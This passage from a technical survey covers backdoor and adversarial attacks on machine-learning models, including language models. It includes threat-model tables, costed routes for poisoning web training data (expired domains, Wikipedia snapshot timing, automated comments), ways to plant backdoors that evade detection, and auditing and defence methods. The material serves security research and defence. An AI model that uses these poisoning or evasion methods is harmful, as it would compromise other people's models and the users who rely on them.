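An attacker may know a model's weights but be unable to change them. Anyone can download an open model and compute its gradients, but outsiders can't edit the copy that a company runs as a service. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat knowledge as a separate dimension. They add that seeing the data, code or parameters may be crucial to a strong attack even if the attacker can't modify any of them.

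An attacker can also change a model without seeing it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who tampers only with the code that computes the training loss. This attacker knows the task and the likely architectures, but never sees the training data, the code running or the finished model. As the model trains, the code makes triggered copies of the victim's examples and adds a second loss for them. The right balance between the two losses depends on the data and the model, so the attacker can't set it in advance and the code computes it during training. In three ImageNet experiments, the backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.9 percentage points.

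*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) lists what the attacker knows and what the attacker can alter in separate columns of a table. A white-box evasion attacker, for example, must know the model's parameters and the test data but alters only the test data.

The usual labels mix up these columns. Li and colleagues call a backdoor attack "white-box" if the attacker can see the training set and "black-box" if not, regardless of what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker who supplies a poisoned dataset but never sees the model trained on it is white-box by that definition and grey-box by NIST's.

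### What each attack requires

In the table below, "computation before" means work the attacker can finish without knowing which input they will attack. "Computation at the moment" means work they can do only once they know that input. "None" means the attack doesn't need this kind of access or work.

| Attack | Training data | Weights or code | Inputs in use | Knowledge of the model | Computation before | Computation at the moment |
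|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, artificial trigger | Adds or alters examples | None | Adds the trigger | None | Little: puts the trigger on the examples | None |
| Poisoned data, natural trigger | Adds or alters examples | None | None | None | Writes the examples | None |
| Clean-label poisoning | Alters examples but not labels | None | Adds the trigger | A substitute model is often enough | Computes changes to the poisoned examples | None |
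| Malicious training code | None | Changes the code | Depends on the trigger | The task and likely architectures | None: the victim's training run does it | None |
| Edited weights | None | Changes the weights | Depends on the trigger | The weights | Calculates the new values | None |
| Bit flips in memory | None | Changes a few bits | Depends on the trigger | The weights | Searches for suitable bits | None |
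| Tampered chat template | None | Changes the template | Depends on the trigger | Very little | None | None |
| AnyDoor | None | None | Alters every image, then adds a word to a question | Gradients | 500 steps over 40 or 80 image-question pairs | None |
| Universal perturbation | None | None | Adds the same change to every input | Gradients, or a substitute model | One search over sample inputs | None |
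| Adversarial example, full access | None | None | Alters one input | Gradients | None | One gradient step or many |
| Adversarial example, queries only | None | None | Alters one input | Answers to queries | None | Often several hundred queries |
| Adversarial example, transfer | None | None | Alters one input | None of the target, all of a substitute | Trains or downloads substitutes | Many steps on the substitutes |
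| Test-time poisoning | None before release | None directly | Sends inputs that the model learns from | A rough idea of the training data | Trains a stand-in model and crafts the poison | None |

Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial attacks by computation, arguing that a backdoor attacker has the trigger ready, while an adversarial attacker must first query the model many times and often can't act in real time. This is true of a perturbation made for one input, but a universal perturbation is also ready in advance. Some triggers also require computation, since the same survey describes attacks that optimise the trigger before poisoning the data. Computation that must wait for the input therefore suggests an ordinary adversarial example, but an attack that doesn't need it could still be a universal perturbation rather than a backdoor.

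An attacker using AnyDoor also has an advantage over a data poisoner, who can't change the trigger once training is over. Lu and colleagues point out that if defenders discover the trigger word, the attacker can compute a new perturbation for a different word. If the perturbation is on a film, however, the attacker has to get to the camera again.

### Who supplies the trigger

Published claims conflict on one column, the one for inputs in use. Vassilev and colleagues write that, in predictive AI, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both training and test data. Li and colleagues write that backdoor attackers must change some part of training but have no additional requirements at inference. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that backdoors activated by a pixel pattern have a "strictly inferior threat model" to universal perturbations, but that other backdoors require no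 change to the input.

The NIST claim about training data is too strong, because the same document says that attackers can also plant backdoors through source code or malicious updates in federated learning. Li and colleagues also go too far in their claim about inference, since they note elsewhere in their survey that with most triggers the attacker has to modify an image to activate the backdoor.

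What a backdoor attacker needs at inference depends on who supplies the trigger:

- The attacker supplies it, for example by sticking a note on a road sign or planting a rare string where an agent will find it. The attacker then needs control of inputs in use, as NIST requires.
- A third party supplies it. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacks, a model classifies every review that contains a certain name as positive. The attacker only has to wait for reviewers to mention the name.
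- The victim supplies it through ordinary use, as with the file paths in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. The attacker needs no access to the deployed system.

Li and colleagues are right when the trigger comes from a third party or the victim, and Vassilev and colleagues are right about the test data when the attacker has to supply the trigger. A paper that reports a backdoor should state who it assumes will supply the trigger, because "no inference-time access" is a strong claim for an attack that works only if someone holds up a printed pattern.

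An attacker who relies on other people to submit the trigger can't decide when the attack happens, and the trigger has to be uncommon. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that the ordinary task and the backdoor require different answers to the same triggered inputs, so a model can be accurate on both only if such inputs are a small share of the total. Even so, if one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a service that handles 50,000 requests a day will set off the backdoor about five times a day. A developer who tests the model on 1,000 ordinary requests has only about a 10% chance of including one with the trigger.

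Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mean "strictly inferior" from the attacker's point of view. A universal perturbation needs no change to the model, so an attacker who must also modify the model does more work for the same result. But "strictly" is accurate only for an attacker who can both see and change the weights, and who could therefore have computed a universal perturbation instead. Someone who poisons a dataset and never sees the model may not have that option, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own attacker, who works only through code, does not. The results also differ somewhat. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that a single pixel can trigger a backdoor in an ImageNet model, which is far less conspicuous than an adversarial patch.

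### What access to training data costs

Until 2023, most work on poisoning assumed, without explaining how, that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker would do it and what it would cost. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the listed domains have since expired, and an attacker can buy them and put different images at the old addresses.

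At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images. To test whether this would be enough, Carlini and colleagues trained a model on a local copy of that dataset with 1,000 images replaced and no captions changed. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. This was targeted poisoning of one image, not a backdoor with a trigger, but it shows that an attacker with a small budget could affect such a model.

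A second method exploits the predictable schedule on which Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a malicious edit is live when Wikipedia copies the article, the published copy will contain it permanently.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which let a user verify that a downloaded picture is the original. Three other datasets, released after the paper's first version, had no such checks. The $60 figure is best treated as a historical price for one kind of dataset. It doesn't apply to someone who downloads with the checks switched on, or to text that a developer collects directly from the web.

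Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for a simple backdoor, but an attacker would still have to get them into a corpus of web text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that would be for someone who can only post comments on other people's websites, using automated accounts. Such a comment has to pass three stages before it reaches a training corpus:

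- The page must accept comments. The researchers detected a comment system on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages on which many developers train.
- The comment must survive when software extracts the plain text from the page. In simulations, 71.9% did.
- The page must then pass the developer's filters for format, language and quality. About 5.5% did.

Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus must attempt n/0.0013 pages, which is about 190,000 for 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this within reach of automated commenting. They also tested online advertisements, which didn't work because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

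The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. It counts pages on which the researchers detected a comment system, but some of those sites will require a login or have moderators who delete spam. The poisoned comments in the simulation averaged 37.5 words, far fewer than Souly and colleagues' documents, so 250 comments contain much less poison. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish, the attack for which 250 documents were enough, but about two thirds of the false claims about companies and products survived.

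At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to attempt nearly 400 million pages to get the roughly 500,000 documents of Hu and colleagues' main experiment into a corpus. Comments are therefore not a practical route for this attack, but an attacker with a better route, such as a website that developers are known to trust, would need far fewer attempts.

### How realistic the other kinds of access are

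Many companies train on private data instead. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and asked what outsiders could access. All six types of attack they considered were possible at some companies. However, research on poisoning and backdoors tended to assume that attackers could alter an impractically large share of the training data, and research on black-box evasion assumed that they could make too many queries. The survey did not include people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so its results may not apply to language models trained on the open web.

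Access to gradients depends almost entirely on whether the developer releases the weights. If the model is open, the attacker only has to compute them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers of network intrusion detectors have neither gradients nor a way to send queries, and cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade one. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because a successful evasion looks like normal traffic in the logs. But it fits what researchers know about real attackers elsewhere, who tend to use simpler methods.

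Vassilev and colleagues describe real attacks on the face-recognition service ID.me. In the second half of 2020, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some with masks and others with deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later charged a man with using wigs to get past the checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attackers had to be able to show something to a camera, but didn't need to know anything about the model.

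The documented poisoning incidents required just as little access. Users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot corrupted it within a day of its release in 2016 by talking to it. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. Someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, so that it would misclassify that family of ransomware. All three systems learned from material that anyone could send, so the attackers needed only an ordinary user's access.

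The cost of gaining write access to code is harder to estimate. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three of the most popular open-source projects for training neural networks and found that the automated tests checked the shape of the loss but not whether its value was correct. An attacker would still have to get the malicious change past a human reviewer, or compromise the account of someone who can commit code without review.

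### Why attackers cannot be ranked on one scale

Papers often call one attacker stronger than another, which makes sense only if the stronger one can do everything the weaker one can. An attacker with 1,000 queries is stronger than one with ten. Malicious suppliers of datasets, training platforms and finished models can also be ranked this way, in the order Li and colleagues give.

In most comparisons between attack families, each attacker has powers the other lacks, so they can't be ranked by strength. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' paper can write up to 0.1% of a pretraining corpus but knows nothing about the architecture, the rest of the data or how the developer will deploy the agent. Another attacker may have downloaded a finished model's weights and be able to compute any gradient, but can change only the inputs they send. Only the poisoner can make a stranger's agent run a command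 without ever contacting it. But the attacker with the weights can start on a model that finished training yesterday, whereas the poisoner has to wait for the next training run.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) separately varies what the attacker knows about the model's input features and about its algorithm. Evasion attacks were very sensitive to gaps in knowledge of the features, such as not knowing whether a self-driving car's camera has a wide or a narrow angle. Gaps in knowledge of the algorithm could mislead the attacker. When the attacker practised on a smaller network than the victim's, almost all attacks succeeded on the practice network, but the attacker could infer little from this about how they would do on the real one.

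A defence against a supposedly stronger attacker may therefore not stop a weaker one. Comparing a model's weights with the developer's originals can reveal that someone has edited them, but it won't stop an attacker who fools the model by putting a sticker on a road sign.

### A threat-model form

Eight lines are enough to record the access behind most attacks. Writing "none" where the attacker needs nothing helps the reader, because a blank could mean either "not needed" or "not considered". The examples are Hu and colleagues' natural-trigger backdoor, Jia and colleagues' transfer attack on commercial models, and AnyDoor with a film on the lens, as Lu and colleagues propose.

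| | Backdoor attack: natural trigger | Adversarial example: transfer attack | Test-time backdoor: AnyDoor on a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | An agent runs the attacker's command | A model describes one photograph as if it were another | A model gives the attacker's answer to questions with a trigger word, and its usual answers otherwise |
| Can change | Adds text, up to 0.1% of the pretraining corpus | One photograph, by up to 16/255 per colour value | Every image from the camera, and the attacker's own questions |
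| Can see | Nothing about the model, its training or its deployment | The weights of five substitute models, but not the target's | The target's weights, to compute gradients |
| Can query | Not needed | Only to submit the finished photograph | Only to ask the question with the trigger |
| Setup (t_set) and carrier | Before or during pretraining; training data, then weights | When the photograph arrives; a single input | When the film goes on the lens; the sensor |
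| Activation (t_act) and who supplies the trigger | When a certain kind of file path appears; the victim's ordinary use | Same moment as setup; no trigger | When a question contains the trigger word; the attacker |
| Computation before, and at the moment | Generates the documents; none | Obtains the substitute models; 300 steps for each photograph | 500 steps over 40 or 80 image-question pairs; none |
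| What the defender can see and do | Controls all of training, but doesn't know the trigger | Sees the photograph only when it arrives | Controls the model and can inspect the camera |

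## Telling a planted trigger from one found in a clean model

An auditor often receives a finished model without the data, code or records behind it. Suppose a city has bought a traffic-sign classifier from a supplier that has since closed. The auditor can run the model and read its weights but can't observe t_set, because any tampering happened before the model arrived. If the auditor discovers a small pattern that makes the model classify almost any sign as a speed-limit sign, the pattern could be a planted trigger, which an attacker built into the model, or a found trigger, which exploits a weakness that ordinary training left.

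Definitions of a backdoor often avoid this problem by comparing two models. Under Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition of a pixel-pattern backdoor, adding the pattern to an image makes the backdoored model give the attacker's label, while a normal model still gives the correct one. The auditor can't make this comparison because they have only one of the two models.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

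Trigger inversion means working backwards from a model to a pattern that could serve as its trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), introduced the version on which much later work builds. The auditor needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. For each class t, the method looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel (0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it):

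x' = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

minimise over m and Δ: average of L(f(x'), t) + λ × |m|

The first term is small when the model classifies the altered images as t. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The method adjusts λ during optimization to keep the pattern small while the model still classifies more than 99% of the altered images as t.

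A planted trigger gives every image a shortcut into the attacker's class, so the smallest pattern for that class can't be larger than the trigger itself. The other classes have no shortcut and should need larger patterns. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the sizes across classes:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the pattern sizes from their median. A class's index is its pattern size's distance from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The method flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose a model has ten classes with pattern sizes of 10, 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 80. The median is 52.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the divisor is about 18.5. The method flags the class with size 10, whose index is 42.5/18.5, or about 2.3, but not the class with size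 30, whose index is about 1.2.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six image classifiers with backdoors and on a clean version of each. Every backdoored model had a class with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. The method also flagged 23 harmless classes in one backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. It flagged no classes in the clean version, so the backdoor may have made other people's classes easier to reach too. However, these backdoors were strong, with poison rates of 10% to 20% in the four models that Wang and colleagues poisoned themselves.

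Even in a backdoored model, the search may not return the attacker's trigger. For those four models, the recovered patterns appeared in the right place, though usually with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. The other two models were backdoored by a different attack, which designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. Their recovered patterns were in the wrong place and far smaller than the originals, at 311 against 3,481 in one case. These patterns exploited the backdoor, since they activated the same neurons as the planted trigger, but an investigator searching photographs for them would have missed the real trigger.

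### Why the same search succeeds on clean models

Neural Cleanse holds the weights fixed and searches for one change that sends many inputs to a chosen class. An attacker would compute a targeted universal perturbation the same way, and nothing in the formula refers to poisoning. The search returns a pattern for every class even on a clean model, so Neural Cleanse flags a model as backdoored only if one of the patterns is unusually small.

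A small pattern can make a model predict a class that nobody poisoned. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes cases in which Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for such a class. In one test on CIFAR-10, the trigger recovered for "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, so a classifier that predicts "airplane" when it is added to an image is arguably working correctly.

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) tried to use the resemblance between triggers and universal perturbations to detect backdoors. In their view, Neural Cleanse can mistake a feature of the class, such as an airplane's wings, for a trigger, and can miss triggers more complex than a simple patch because it starts from a random pattern. Their method first computes a targeted universal perturbation for each class, then shrinks it to the pixels that matter most. They expected the perturbation to use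 the backdoor's shortcut if there was one. In one backdoored model, the final size was 4.49 for the attacker's class and 53.76 on average for the others.

Across the paper's tables, Universal Soldier flagged 171 of 175 backdoored models and none of 65 clean ones, although the paper's conclusion gives 157 of 160 backdoored models. Neural Cleanse flagged 148 of the 175 and no clean ones. Its 27 misses included all 15 models backdoored with an attack that changes the trigger for every image. These results support the idea that planted shortcuts tend to be unusually short, but they don't establish that an unusually short shortcut was planted. Xu and colleagues trained the clean models themselves on standard datasets, and a clean model from elsewhere may have unusually short shortcuts that nobody planted.

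Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for counterparts of 20 kinds of planted backdoor from the literature. They found 315 of these, which they call natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to a single class. Adding one ordinary word to film reviews flipped a model's classification of about 90% of the test reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

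Tao and colleagues compare the 0.9% patch with a planted trigger that covered 4.6% of the picture, and conclude that clean models can be more vulnerable than backdoored ones. That comparison is not quite fair, because an attacker chooses the size of a planted trigger, and a much smaller pattern may exploit the same backdoor, as in the 311 against 3,481 case. A fair test would run the same search on both models. Still, the 0.9% patch shows that a small trigger is not necessarily a planted one.

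Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors. Each of those 65 was a real weakness, but an auditor would have been wrong to report it as sabotage. Tao and colleagues trace most natural backdoors to the make-up of the training data. They knew the models were clean, which the scans couldn't have shown, because the files came from trusted sources, mostly the official site of a major software library and popular code repositories.

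### Strings that worked but were not the planted ones

In one track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, described in NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, entrants had to find triggers that were planted in language models and known to the organisers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that each model had 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants knew all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

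The organisers scored how reliably a submitted string made the model produce the harmful output, and how closely the submitted strings matched the wording of the planted triggers, which was called recall. The winning team scored 98.7% on the first measure and 16.7% on recall. Random sentences of a similar kind would have given a recall of 14% to 17%, because some words match by chance. The winning team could therefore make the model misbehave almost every time while having learned essentially nothing about the planted triggers.

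In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), members of a winning team explain why. They started their search at planted triggers they already knew and found that small changes made about two thirds of them more effective. A search for the most effective string will therefore usually move away from a planted trigger, even if it starts there. They also noticed one possible trace of the planting. Starting from a known trigger for an unrelated output greatly sped up the search, sometimes cutting it to between one and three steps, as if the planted triggers were connected inside the model, but they did not work out why.

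A real auditor would have a harder task because they would lack the list of harmful outputs, the sample triggers and the original model that these entrants had. But the challenge asked for exact triggers, and Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier. The competition did not test this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between strings that work and strings that match the planted triggers will widen in larger models, but leaves this for future research.

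### Recovering triggers from language models since 2025

Later methods try to separate planted triggers from the many other strings that produce the same output. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, added a verification stage that tests each candidate with reworded prompts and small alterations to tell real triggers from adversarial strings that behave similarly. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) excludes words that naturally go with the suspected output before searching. If "wonderful" pushes a review towards "positive", that isn't evidence of tampering. But an attacker may have chosen such a word as the trigger, and the paper warns that excluding too many words can remove the real one.

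Whether a search recovers a planted trigger still depends heavily on the case. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that several rival methods recovered a planted one-token trigger for some combinations of dataset, model and poison rate but not others. Attackers can also make the search harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor with two triggers, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The attacker trains the model to ignore either trigger alone, so a search that tries one position at a time cannot detect when it has found one of them.

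Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner (2026) relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. It has the model generate text, looks for repeated fragments that could be left over from poisoned examples, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

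Searching for memorised poison is a better way to tell whether a trigger was planted than trigger inversion, because a model can't have memorised text it never saw. A recovered fragment that pairs a trigger with the harmful output is evidence about the training data, whereas a string found by an optimiser shows only that the model has a weakness. But the fragment could have been in the data for innocent reasons, and an attacker who edits a few neurons directly, as Zeng and colleagues did, may leave no poisoned text to recover.

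The scanner may also miss triggers that have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

### When the training data contain the trigger innocently

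Having the training data would help the auditor but might not show whether a trigger was planted. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on these images tended to label other images as cats when someone added a hat. But a dataset could also contain many cats in hats simply because people like to photograph them.

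A test that examines only the data cannot reliably tell a planted trigger from one that arose naturally. An attacker could build a dataset identical to one collected from owners who like to put hats on their cats. The test must give the same answer for both datasets, so it is wrong about one of them. ImageNet already contains natural cases, since adding a tennis ball to a picture makes classifiers answer "tennis ball", and nobody planted that association.

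Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something, and they describe how each common assumption can fail:

- Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representations. An attacker who knows of the defence can design poison that doesn't.
- The trigger is small or has a certain shape, as Neural Cleanse assumes. A hat is neither.
- Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. Clean-label poison can.
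- The features a model needs each appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. In real datasets, many useful features are rare.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To measure a feature's strength, they let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength is then

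s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of one more such example. Another picture of a rare dog breed teaches a model a lot about that breed, while another picture with some sky in it teaches it very little. The defence removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. If the planted trigger isn't the strongest, then some natural feature would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should pick out the planted one first.

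Their argument is about principle and rests on examples rather than a formal impossibility proof. It doesn't show that detection fails in practice, and their own method worked on a variety of standard attacks. The argument also assumes that the auditor has no record of where the data came from. If the auditor knows that one contributor supplied all the cats in hats, the two imaginary datasets are no longer identical.

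### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of limit, which is that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. A backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

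One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model can't find an input on which the two models differ without breaking the signature scheme. This guarantee doesn't cover an auditor with the weights, who might notice the part that checks signatures.

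Other constructions stay hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. They apply to two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer, in which training starts from a large set of random numbers. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

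These theorems show that an auditor can't certify a model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors merely because every test came back negative. But they have little bearing on the backdoors that auditors are likely to meet, because they don't cover data poisoning or modern language models with weights open to inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would usually be detectable, because known statistical tests pick up the traces.

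Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the undetectable backdoor constructed in 2022 for random Fourier features. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so an attacker would do better with an ordinary adversarial attack.

Their own construction covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m, the remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. Unlike the triggers discussed so far, this backdoor maps very different inputs to almost the same output. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, no test can tell backdoored models from clean ones with an advantage much above √(m/n), even with unlimited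 computing time. That bound is about 0.1 when the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold.

Bogdanov and colleagues find that honestly trained models of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs. Only a trainer who chose the random numbers with a particular pair in mind can find one efficiently. The planted and clean models therefore have the same sort of weakness, and the main difference is that somebody knows where it is in the planted one.

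Attempts to extend these results to the networks in common use are incomplete. The backdoor in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) withstood the defences that examine a model's weights, but the paper does not prove that it is undetectable. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines undetectability by comparison with a chosen set of clean models, which need not be models that any real training method produces. An auditor who knows how the supplier normally trains its models might therefore notice a difference.

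### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, choose a random number u and use P to compute x + u, y − u, and the sum of those two answers. The u cancels out. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right result, without looking for the faulty inputs.

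A backdoored model is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. To get the answer for a suspicious input, the defender runs the model on random inputs drawn from the normal range instead and works out the answer from those outputs. Adding noise to the suspicious input, a common defence against adversarial examples, can fail here because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near the chosen one.

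The method requires the correct answers to follow a known kind of rule. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They assume nothing about the model itself. Nobody knows such a rule for recognising road signs or writing computer code, so for now the proof shows that a backdoor can be removed without anyone detecting it, but doesn't give the city's auditor a usable tool. The defence still depends on an assumption about the data, which fits the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues.

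A more practical option is to repair any weakness the search turns up, whatever its origin. Tao and colleagues retrained models on the natural backdoors they had found and removed most of them, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Repair may matter more to the city than assigning blame, since a vandal with a sticker can use a found trigger just as well as a planted one. But retraining is not guaranteed to remove a trigger that the search missed.

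### What an auditor can report

How much the auditor can claim depends on what they have besides the model.

| Finding | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "A trigger exists" | The pattern works on clean inputs that the search did not use | Whether anyone planted it |
| "It is smaller than in comparable clean models" | The same search, with the same settings, on clean models with the same architecture and similar training data | Whether this model has an unusual natural weakness |
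| "It was planted" | Records that show the change entering the data, code or weights, and a model made without that change that ignores the trigger | Who did it and whether they meant to, unless the records show that too |
| "The search found no trigger" | A description of the kinds and sizes of trigger the search could have found | Whether the model has a trigger of another kind |

The strength of a comparison with clean models depends on how many the auditor trains. Suppose the auditor trains 19 clean classifiers and the suspect model has a smaller trigger than any of them. If the suspect model were clean and comparable to the rest, the probability of this would be one in 20. That justifies a closer look at the supplier but not an accusation. The auditor should also decide in advance which class to compare, or compare the smallest trigger from each model, because searching 43 classes of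 road sign gives 43 chances to find an unusually small trigger by luck.

The auditor can determine t_set only from records. For example, the supplier's archive might contain 300 images of stop signs with the same sticker and the wrong label, all uploaded from one account on one day. If a classifier retrained without those images ignores the sticker, the auditor can report that the trigger was planted and give the upload date.

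## Choosing defences that act at the right stage

Only the supplier of the city's traffic-sign classifier could have filtered the training data or trained the model differently. The city can still inspect and repair the weights, check that nobody alters them later, and screen the pictures from the camera.

Wu and colleagues list what a defender controls at each of their five stages. Before training, the defender controls the data and the architecture. During training, they control the whole procedure, including the loss and the algorithm. After training, they have a possibly backdoored model and perhaps a small set of clean data. Once the model is on a device, they have the installed copy, and once it is answering queries, they control only the inputs. A company that trains and runs its own model can act at all five stages, while the customer of an online service can usually act only at the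 last.

A defence that looks for an attack must examine the right carrier after t_set. A data filter that runs in March can't find poison added in April, and no data filter can find a film on a camera lens. Robust training can happen before t_set because it prepares the model for future attacks.

### Filtering the training data

Spectral signatures, one of the best-known filters, looks for poisoned examples by their effect on a model:

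1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. For every example with a given label, record the model's activations, which are the values of its internal neurons.
3. Subtract the average for that label and find the direction in which the remaining values vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, and remove those with the highest scores.
5. Train a new model on the rest.

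The filter relies on the trigger activating neurons that ordinary examples of the class do not. Activation clustering, a related method, splits each class's activations into two groups and checks whether either looks suspicious. Both methods need a trained model to inspect the training data, so the defender has to train twice.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested two filters, spectral signatures and clustering, on CIFAR-10. At a poison rate of 5% with wrong labels, 81.6% of the images that spectral signatures removed were poisoned, compared with 100% of those that clustering removed. With correctly labelled poison and an adversarially trained model, the figures fell to 50.1% and 48.2%.

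Those figures are no better than chance. All the poison was in one of ten equally large classes and made up half of that class, so removing images from it at random would also have been right half the time. At a poison rate of 1%, random removal would be right 10% of the time, and the filters scored 10.6% and 9.59%. Weng and colleagues changed the labels and the training method together, so the test doesn't show which change made the filters fail.

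### Training a model to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. The developer attacks the model throughout training and makes it learn from the results:

minimise over w: average of [ maximum over δ of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each batch of images, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current weights, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the perturbed images. These updates reduce the effect of similar perturbations later and do not require inspecting any carrier.

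The defence slows training and lowers clean accuracy. Weng and colleagues used five PGD steps per batch on CIFAR-10. Each step takes about as long as an ordinary update, so training takes roughly six times as long. Clean accuracy fell from 90% to 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.4% to 55.5% on ImageNet.

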